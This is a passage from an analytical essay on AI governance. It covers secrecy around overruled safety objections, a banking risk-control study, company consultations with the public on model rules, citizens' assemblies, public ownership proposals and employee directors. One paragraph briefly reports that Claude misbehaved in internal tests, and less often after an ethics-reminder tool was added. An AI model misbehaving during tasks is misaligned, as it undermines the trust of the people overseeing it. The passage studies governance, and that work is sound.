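Secrecy distorts all of these comparisons in the companies' favour. Suppose safety staff object to ten models, and management delays three and releases the other seven. If the company announces only the delays, outsiders will see three objections, all of them heeded, and conclude that the system always works, when it worked in three cases out of ten. The public knows about Kolter's testimony only because Musk sued, and the lawsuit might also have revealed overruled objections if the lawyers had asked about them.

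Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked in Fortune for "predictable, verifiable pacing". Both requests are modest. Outsiders would learn more from a yearly list of objections, with dates and results but no technical details, than from another announcement of a pause.

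### What banks can teach

Because there are so few AI companies, it helps to look at banking, which has more companies and a longer history. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the finance professors Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied whether banks with strong, independent risk managers took fewer dangerous risks. They examined more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1995 and 2010.

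They built an index from banks' public filings. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and earned a salary close to the chief executive's, which they treated as a sign of influence. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included independent directors with banking experience. One of their main measures of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days.

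Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better results during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time. This partly addresses the problem of founders' beliefs, because a bank's long-standing cautious culture cannot explain why its risk fell after it strengthened its controls. But a new, more cautious chief executive might appoint a powerful risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year.

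The study's findings support some features of the SSC, whose independent members include at least two with relevant expertise, Kolter and Christiano. The findings are less favourable to OpenAI's reorganisation in July, which put the head of safety under a vice president who also oversees research. In the study's terms, the company gained expertise on the board but may have made its managers less independent. The index has almost no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, because the trustees choose directors and do not manage risk.

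Banks differ from AI companies in ways that limit the comparison. They have had supervisors with legal powers for generations, which may be one reason bank executives listen to risk officers. Bank losses are also easy to measure. A drop in share price reflects harm to shareholders, but the worst harm from an AI model could affect people who own no shares, so an AI company could look safe by this measure while endangering others. Still, the study gives a reason to think that a risk function with status and direct access to the board can influence what a company does.

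### No test of public participation

None of this evidence concerns public participation. Other directors chose the members of Kolter's committee, and Anthropic's trustees choose one another. The bank study measured the power of executives and expert directors, and the safety grades came from experts. Ordinary people had no formal role in any of the six decisions in 2026.

The public's influence has been indirect at most. Two elected attorneys general made OpenAI state in writing that the SSC can halt a release, and elected politicians put pressure on the company after the Hugging Face incident. These cases suggest that governments can strengthen a board or frighten a company into caution. They do not show whether a director the public had helped choose would have asked about the unmonitored tests in June, or whether a citizens' assembly would have kept Mythos restricted for longer than Anthropic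 did.

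## Asking the public how AI models should behave

AI companies have asked many thousands of people how a model should behave once people are using it. A company has to decide, for example, whether its chatbot may write erotica or take a side in a political argument. Anthropic sets out its decisions in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI sets out its own in the Model Spec. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, so a new sentence in one can change the answers that millions of people get.

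*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers alone should not decide how models behave. But a consultation by itself only lets other people advise.

### Six levels of public control

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much power a company or government has handed over to democratic processes. They took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI model may go in persuading people.

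| Level | What the public's process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs | Participants make recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | Participants write finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them in a way it set out beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The rules take effect unless they turn out to be unworkable |
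| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a certain condition is met, such as the planned deployment of a new model |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes, and check each other |

A company can be at different levels on different subjects. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one at L2 for release decisions and L4 for its models' rules. A higher level is not always better, since a binding decision by people who have heard only one side could be worse than the company's own. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether the participants resemble the population, understand the subject and have time to discuss it, and whether the company has any legal or technical way to bind itself.

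Several of the people who wrote the paper work for Meta or for organisations that run public consultations, so they have reasons to want more consultations. The scale is just as useful to critics, because it shows how little control a company has given up.

### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

By 2024 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on public deliberation, which Malkin and Alnemr (2024) reviewed in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*.

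OpenAI announced its "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme in May 2023 and gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of asking the public about AI. One of its sample questions was when, if ever, a model should criticise public figures. According to the Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, the teams' methods ranged from polls with discussion to groups of residents who tried to make a model misbehave. The teams' conclusions were only advisory, and OpenAI did not promise to apply any of them to a model.

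Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on what it calls Community Forums. The lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts. They then answer the survey again, and the lab looks at how their answers have changed.

The first forum on generative AI, in 2023, had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They viewed AI more positively afterwards, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the opinions of people with and without experience of using chatbots moved closer together. A second forum, in 2024, involved about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A control group of around 1,000 others answered both surveys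 without joining the discussions, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Opinions about AI can shift within weeks when it is heavily in the news, and comparing the two groups separates that shift from the effect of the discussions.

Siu (2025), the Stanford lab's associate director, reports in *Let the Public Govern AI* that people in both forums were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly told what was going on. Ovadya and colleagues rate the forums L1 because they only inform Meta's policies and products.

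Participants liked AI better after a forum that Meta had commissioned, a result that suits the company. They may have learned more about AI, but a company that chooses the subject can also steer the discussion towards uses that people find attractive. A forum on job losses might have moved opinion the other way.

### How a thousand Americans wrote rules for Claude

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, trained a model on principles that came from the public. They recruited a group of about 1,000 American adults that roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

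Participants used Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions. Each person saw one short statement at a time and could agree, disagree or pass. They could also add their own statements but could not reply to each other. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful or made no sense.

Software then sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two groups with different opinions. To choose principles that both groups could accept, the researchers used a score from Polis that is roughly the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 85 per cent of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the large group but only 30 per cent of the small one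 scores 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29, even though 82 per cent of all participants support it, almost as many as support the first.

This way of counting stops a large group from imposing its principles on a small one, but it also lets the large group block principles that the small one wants. The statements that failed because the groups disagreed included one that would have had the AI prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The method therefore produces a document that few people object to, but that does not necessarily protect the people most at risk.

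The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing two answers. A statement that AI should admit when it doesn't know something might become "choose the response that is more open about what it does not know". Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, needs instructions in this form because one model writes two answers to the same request and another picks the one that fits a principle better. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

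Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reported that about half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the company's own. The public's version emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions measured. When asked about a contentious topic, it tended to reframe the topic positively, while the other model tended to refuse to answer.

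The experiment shows that a developer can train on the public's principles without making the model worse. It is weaker evidence that the public writes better principles, because the two constitutions differed in wording and style as well as values, and any of these differences could have reduced the bias.

Both models were for research. Anthropic later used one clause from the public's constitution, on respect for the rights of people with disabilities, to train a Claude model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues rate the project L1 and think it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had settled beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would reject them.

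### OpenAI's ranking exercise

In February 2025, OpenAI described its pilot studies with around 1,000 people as a step towards much broader public input. That August it published a full study, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

Each participant looked at between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible answers to each request, explained their ranking and wrote down what a good answer should do. OpenAI then had a model read the Model Spec and rank the same answers in the order the Spec seemed to require.

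On average, people agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, a random ranking would have matched people's choices 50 per cent of the time, so the agreement is substantial but less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also admits that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' regardless of the Spec's content. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

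OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and checked whether those changes would bring the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and suggested changes, and a model checked these against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed, but one researcher cannot read the explanations of a million people.

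OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), it accepted a clearer rule on political content, which allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports this change and describes two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

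So OpenAI accepted a clarification of something it already allowed, and held back the two changes that would have let the chatbot do more. It had good reason to be cautious, since a person who ranks four answers to one request is not thinking about what happens if a campaign sends ten million such requests. But OpenAI did not go back to the participants with its concerns or with the final wording. OpenAI also says that a change is less likely to succeed the higher a rule stands in the Spec's order of priority, which means the public has the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

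In January 2026 OpenAI used the same participants' comments to build a test of its models. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 requests. A criterion's weight is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it adds 6 × 2 = 12 points to an answer that meets it. One person's own criterion, rated 10 by that person alone, adds 10. At the same average rating, 16 people count only twice as much as one, so unusual ideas can still affect the score.

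The criteria often conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. OpenAI therefore also made a shorter list for each request, usually of four popular and compatible criteria. Its GPT-5 models generally met about two of the four. This looks worse than the 80 per cent agreement, but the two figures measure different things. A version of GPT-5 that more often goes along with harmful requests scored lowest, which suggests that the participants wanted some limits. Hitzig and colleagues call the scores a diagnostic tool and do not regard a higher score as always better, and OpenAI has no obligation to improve them.

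### Six companies ask about AI agents

Stanford extended Meta's forums to other companies in November 2025. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six companies. Academics and nonprofits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*.

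Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a forum on how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants were happy to give agents repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before finishing the task. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to their culture, as long as the agent asks about it rather than guessing from their language or location.

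These answers are specific enough for a company to use. For example, a bank's AI agent could prepare a transfer and wait for the customer to confirm it. But in its March 2026 account, Meta named no product that any of the six companies changed because of the forum, and "where do users see the most value" could be a market research question. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for later in 2026.

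### Anthropic's surveys and hard questions

Anthropic has consulted more people than anyone else, though mostly through surveys. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent who trusted the federal government and 43 per cent who trusted independent experts. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing such an unflattering result. It has also used an automated interviewer to interview 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, but they had already chosen to use its product.

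A smaller exercise had a more visible effect on research. Over several months, Anthropic met scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, they discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's staff then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), although it is unclear how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Anthropic hopes that the conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution. As experts on moral traditions, the participants could offer ideas that a survey would be unlikely to produce, but nobody had chosen them to represent the public.

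In July 2026 Anthropic invited everybody to send in their hardest questions about AI. The Stable reported that an advertising agency, Mother, made the campaign. One participant on the website, Anthropic's *There's hope in hard questions*, is Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness and asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker. The first sample question Anthropic gives is "Who decides the rules for AI?" In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company promises to track and report what it does about the questions, and to be clear about where it might fall short. Most surveys don't promise to answer participants in this way, but the promise still leaves every decision with Anthropic.

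### Nobody asked about a release

None of these consultations asked the public whether or when to release a model. Anthropic's survey came closest. It gave people a list of ways to make sure that AI benefits humanity and let them pick three. Slowing AI development for safety was chosen by 27 per cent, behind holding companies liable for harm (47 per cent) and putting safety before growth (44 per cent). The other 73 per cent did not necessarily oppose a slowdown, since it may have been their fourth choice. The question was also about the whole industry, so the answers do not show what people thought a company should do with its next model.

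Ovadya and colleagues think the case for deciding something democratically is strongest when the decision affects third parties who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is the safety threshold that a highly capable model must meet before release.

By these criteria, the companies have mostly consulted the public on questions where its claim to a say is weaker. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone can change the settings or switch to another chatbot, but they can't opt out of an attack on their hospital. The distinction is imperfect because rules of behaviour also cover whether a model helps with hacking, but the consultations hardly touched on that either.

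A forum can discuss release policy in advance, even if release decisions themselves involve secrecy and urgent deadlines. For example, participants could discuss a model that finds security holes in software. They could say how long a company should let only defenders use it while they fix those holes, if the delay also holds up useful research. Stanford's format, with briefings and experts on both sides, would suit this question far better than OpenAI's ranking exercise.

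### Token participation or practice for something more

The Odyssean Institute calls OpenAI's grants "market research masquerading as a public good" and notes that they had no connection to the company's release decisions. It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's public constitution, which influenced only part of the training and changed nothing else about the model. It also quotes some participants' statements, such as "AI should be more convenient", as evidence that the organisers had not explained enough. The institute has its own deliberative process to promote, but these criticisms are largely accurate.

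None of the consultations went above L1. The companies chose the questions, and participants could not appeal when a company rejected a proposal. Outside experts in law, psychology and philosophy gave input on Claude's current constitution, from January 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. As thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the document does not specify who must approve changes to it, so the public has no guaranteed part in the next revision.

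Critics also fear that consultations make the companies' power look legitimate. If companies wanted that effect, they have had little success with the public, since only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies after more than two years of such projects. Consultations might sway legislators more, because a company that can point to a forum of 500 people may find it easier to argue that a law is unnecessary, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

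Defenders reply that companies and the public need to learn how to do this before it becomes binding. Ovadya and colleagues warn that taking on too much at once can backfire, and OpenAI's study supports them. If its results had been binding at L3, OpenAI might have had to let its chatbot write political messages for individual voters, because many participants liked the idea and none had first discussed mass manipulation. A binding process needs to include that discussion before people decide.

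Companies seem to be learning how to consult the public. Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote OpenAI's report on the 2023 grants, was a core contributor to the 2025 study, which led to a change in the Model Spec. Stanford's forums have grown from one company to six. But so far the companies have got better at asking the public without giving up more power. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles in 2023, while its larger projects in 2026 collected opinions and questions. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's forums, writes that many early projects were considered "nice to have" and were easily cut off from the main decisions. He thinks public anxiety now gives companies a commercial reason to go further.

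Meta has already shown that a company can give outsiders binding power over some of its decisions. Its Oversight Board, a group of experts, decides whether individual posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, a power that Ovadya and colleagues rate L4. But losing a case over a single post has very little effect on Meta. The company kept control over its general policy, where the board can only give advice, rated L1. The board's members also do not represent the public.

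Siu, who has run hundreds of deliberative polls, says voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for more. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that a randomly chosen council select constitutions for models that the government buys. A company that wanted to reach L2 could act without waiting for either. Before its next consultation, it could publish the grounds on which it may reject a proposal, and then adopt every proposal that those grounds don't rule out. OpenAI gave its reasons only afterwards, so the participants who ranked answers could not know which of their preferences might be adopted.

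## Giving the public, users or workers binding power

Facebook went further than any of these consultations in 2009, when it gave its users votes that could bind the company. After a revolt over its terms of service, it promised to hold a vote whenever more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change to its main policies. The result was binding if at least 30 per cent of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

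| Vote | Votes cast | Result | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, on new terms of service | Over 600,000 | 74% for the new terms | 0.3% |
| June 2012, on privacy and terms | 342,632 | 87% for keeping the old rules | 0.04% |
| December 2012, on ending the votes and sharing data with Instagram | 668,872 | 88% against the changes | 0.07% |

Facebook had about a billion users by the last vote, so the result would have bound the company only if some 300 million people had voted, almost 450 times as many as did. Facebook treated the result as advice and abolished user voting, arguing that the system had rewarded the number of comments rather than their quality.

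Facebook had some reason to set a turnout threshold, because the 669,000 people who felt strongly enough to vote may not have wanted the same things as the other 99.93 per cent of users. But it chose a level that no vote on a privacy policy was likely to reach. A thousand randomly chosen users would probably have been a better guide to what users wanted, without needing a turnout rule.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can overrule

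Meta, Facebook's parent company, later gave its Oversight Board binding power over individual posts. Since 2020, users have been able to appeal to the board after Meta has rejected their appeal. Meta can also refer cases, and the board chooses a few of all those submitted. It normally has 90 days to decide, or 30 in urgent cases. Meta must then carry out the decision within seven days unless doing so would break the law.

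Meta pays for the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish members for an unwelcome decision. But Meta chose the first trustees and co-chairs, and the co-chairs helped it choose the other members, all without a vote by users.

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove a post, but it cannot force Meta to suspend an account or change its rules. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta has to respond to recommendations but does not have to follow them, and it refused. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful content. The board later criticised Meta for acting hastily but could not reverse the new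 rules.

A similar board could rule on AI models, and a contract could oblige the company to obey. But one model can be worth billions of dollars, far more than any post, so a company would be tempted to let the board decide how a chatbot answers an awkward question and keep control of the launch date itself. Even the 30-day procedure would be slow for a launch.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

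A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to match the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and then make decisions or recommendations. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) calls for people chosen this way to help govern AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

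The essay responds to a promise by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models on 12 September 2026, and Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang object that the companies would engage the evaluators and write the risk thresholds themselves. A rival company might not trust the results, and a rival government certainly wouldn't.

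They compare the race to a "stag hunt", a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he expects others to leave.

Invented numbers can show how this differs from a race that nobody can stop. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a company if its rival slows down too, and 0 if the rival races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 if the rival races too. If the company thinks the probability that its rival will slow down is p, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. A trusted witness who raised the company's estimate of p from 50 to 80 per cent would change its decision without forcing it.

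But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be better at every value of p, and no witness would help. Landemore and Tang think the lower number is right, because a temporary lead could end in disaster for everyone, including the leader. A chief executive who thinks the danger is small will think the higher number is right, so the proposal works best on people who are already worried.

If a lottery filled 100 seats in a world assembly in proportion to population, about 17 would go to people from China and four to Americans. The US government might not accept a slowdown decided by such a body, and the Chinese members would go home to a government that punishes dissent.

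A global assembly would also be slow. In Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published the month before, she set out a plan for a world constitution for AI in three stages:

1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology, and produce a first draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators.
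3. Over several years, countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly approves, changes or replaces the text.

The first stage depends on the companies that the constitution is supposed to restrain, because only they can reach so many people so quickly. Landemore admits that their models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 leading models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. Using several companies' models would expose some of this bias, but a handful of companies would still control them all. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not control the process.

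No court could enforce this constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades although many of its signatories violate it. She suggests that countries and companies refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. Those penalties could hurt, but governments and suppliers would have to impose them.

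National citizens' assemblies have had very different results, depending on how their recommendations were handled. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and let ministers and parliament weaken others. Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion. The government put the question to a binding referendum the next year, and the law changed because 66 per cent voted in favour.

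Taiwan has consulted the public on a problem closer to AI. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about scam advertisements that used deepfakes. According to Tang, whose ministry ran the project, it then chose 447 people to match the population, and they discussed the problem online in groups of ten. An idea could go further only if the person proposing it convinced the other nine. Tang says that 85 per cent of the assembly supported the final package, the rest could live with it, and legislators from several parties backed it. Advertisements that impersonated people fell by 94 per cent within a year.

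Tang has an interest in presenting the project as a success, and other measures may explain part of the fall. Still, a randomly chosen group dealt with a technical subject quickly enough to matter. The project dealt with one problem in one country, where the legislature was willing to act, and a global assembly on frontier AI could not count on any of those conditions. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up the first permanent global assembly, with climate as its first subject. It may at least provide some practice.

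### A council of 100 Americans

Frazier avoids the problem of enforcement by relying on US government spending. His People's AI Constitution Council would have 100 members, chosen at random to represent the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions for AI models. A company would have to train its model on one of the three to win any federal contract with that requirement.

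The members would choose among existing drafts instead of writing their own. AI companies and research organisations could submit drafts, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI models, would check the drafts for gaps and serious risks. Their choices would stand for two years, but CAISI could recall the council to consider amendments if AI changed too much.

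A company that disliked all three constitutions could give up its government contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and he thinks other large customers would begin to prefer models that meet the same standard. This would give the council far more power than a consultation, whose organisers can ignore the results. The council would have less power over a company that earns little from the government, and a company could sell the government one model and train the rest differently.

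The easiest way to capture the council would be through the list of candidate documents. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each submitted the document they already use, and the council chose those three, none of the companies would have to change anything. Industry experts would also help write the briefing materials. Members could defend themselves better if they could call their own witnesses, reject the whole list and ask for new drafts.

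The council would control how models behave but not when companies release them. It might choose a constitution that requires models to refuse to help with hacking, but it would have no say over whether a company releases a model whose safeguards fail in tests. Only Americans could take part, although people elsewhere use the same models.

### A share of the profits or a share of the votes

Public ownership can give people money, power over a company, or both. Sam Altman has mostly talked about money. Quartz (2026) reported that he has called for a public wealth vehicle to spread the gains from AI among citizens. For decades, Alaska has paid its residents from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, but it does not give residents a vote at the oil companies.

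Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would make large AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund, with the aim of giving the public both money and votes. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including those that make chips, data centres or advanced robots. A company such as Google would have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days, and the fund would take half of the AI business.

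Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the $7 trillion fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill allows yearly payments of 5 per cent of the fund's value, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would presumably have to come from dividends, which a company can't pay if it spends everything it earns on computers.

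The payments could also weaken the public's incentive to be cautious. If holding back a dangerous model cut the fund's value by 10 per cent, each person's yearly payment would fall by about $100. People in other countries would share the risk but receive no payment. A profit share without votes has the same disadvantages and gives the public no power to hold the model back.

President Trump has also proposed taking stakes in AI companies. By June, the White House had not said how large the stakes would be or how it would use them, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune found no other official sponsors for Sanders's bill, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

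B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a think tank, told Mother Jones that relying on ownership would mean accepting defeat on other forms of regulation, and that people would be "just passengers on this ride". Cavello would rather fund open-source AI that communities can run and change, and suggests reserving a fifth of each data centre for public uses. These measures would make people less dependent on the big companies. But they would not stop those companies from releasing a dangerous model, and open-source models are even harder to withdraw.

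### Directors for the public

Sanders's bill contains an unusually detailed plan for public directors. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares to put as many representatives as possible on each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. They could not own shares in AI companies, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

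The fund's directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency. Nobody could sue them for doing so, even when it cost shareholders money. This protects directors better than the public benefit corporation form, under which they must also weigh shareholders' returns. But the five goals can conflict, and a director could defend almost any vote on a risky model by citing whichever goal supported it.

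Anthropic would have to issue new shares until the government's fund held half of every class, including the special ones. If the new shares had the same rights as the old ones, the founders' portion of the general vote would fall from about 61 to 31 per cent, other shareholders would have about 19 per cent, and the fund would have 50 per cent. The fund could not win a vote alone, but the other shareholders could not outvote it even together.

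The bill would also dilute the power of the bodies meant to protect the two companies' missions. Anthropic's trust holds the only Class T share, which elects four directors. The fund would get a second, and the trust and the fund would have to agree on those directors. At OpenAI, the fund would take half of the Class N shares that the nonprofit uses to appoint directors. If a future president chose commissioners who wanted faster releases, their directors could push for speed at both companies at once, and the existing bodies would be less able to resist.

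The commission would have to publish its votes every three months and describe its directors' main positions once a year, unless that would reveal important non-public information about the company. A dispute over an unreleased model would probably fall under that exception.

There is a precedent for public directors at Fannie Mae, a private mortgage company with a public purpose, where the US president used to appoint five of the 18 directors. They did not prevent an accounting scandal in the 2000s, after which the company had to correct its past profits by about $6 billion. One scandal is weak evidence about public directors in general, but it suggests that a board seat is of little use to a director who relies on management's figures.

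### "Shared Code": councils, juries and an emergency brake

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* describes changes that companies could make without waiting for Congress. The organisation worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, so it has some experience of what companies will accept. Its main options differ a great deal in how much power they transfer:

| Option | Who takes part | Power |
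|---|---|---|
| Workers' committees | Employees, from engineers to support staff | A say in decisions that managers usually make |
| Stakeholder council | A rotating group of experts and members of the public | A seat on the board, or a contract like the Oversight Board's; its decisions may or may not bind |
| Evaluation juries | Experts in the subject of a test | Score how serious a result is |
| Perpetual purpose trust | Trustees bound to a mission | Owns the company |
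| Golden share | An outside organisation | Can stop particular violations of the mission |

The golden share is the most relevant to releases, because its holder does not need to persuade the board. For example, a company could give a patients' organisation the right to stop any launch that skipped a promised biosecurity test. The organisation could act within a day if somebody told it about the missing test. The right's usefulness would depend on its wording, since a company could define a violation so narrowly that the holder could never use it.

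A stakeholder council would be easier to set up, but the company could also ignore it more easily. The company would presumably choose which issues to send to the council. *Shared Code* suggests sending the "most contentious, polarizing" issues, which could distract from the company's core mission. A chatbot's views on abortion would fit that description better than a launch date. Because the council's members would rotate, they would also need permanent staff who remembered what the company had told earlier members.

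*Shared Code* acknowledges that companies that adopt a purpose trust usually need positive cash flow to borrow or raise money, and that most AI companies lack it. It also cites Etsy, the online marketplace, which investors pressured into dropping its plan to become a public benefit corporation. A company that voluntarily adopts one of these options could abandon it under similar pressure, unless its charter gives someone outside the company a veto.

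### Directors elected by employees

Codetermination gives employees a legal right to elect some of a company's directors. In Germany, they fill a third of the seats on the supervisory board at most companies with more than 500 employees, and half at those with more than 2,000. The supervisory board appoints and dismisses the managers. At the largest companies, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties, so employees can't outvote the owners.

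The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used an abrupt change in German law to study what employee directors do in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, new stock corporations of any size had to give employees a third of the board seats. Corporations founded after 10 August were exempt if they had fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their employee directors.

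The researchers compared companies founded shortly before and shortly after that date. Older companies might differ from younger ones for other reasons, so they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. If the gap between older and younger companies is larger among stock corporations than among limited liability companies, employee directors probably explain the difference.

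The study found that companies with employee directors built up more capital, such as machinery and buildings, and outsourced less of their work. Wages were no higher, and there was no clear effect on profits. Economists had often predicted that owners would invest less if workers had more power, for fear that workers would take the returns as higher wages. The study weakens the objection that employee directors would drive investors away, although none of these companies had to raise tens of billions of dollars.

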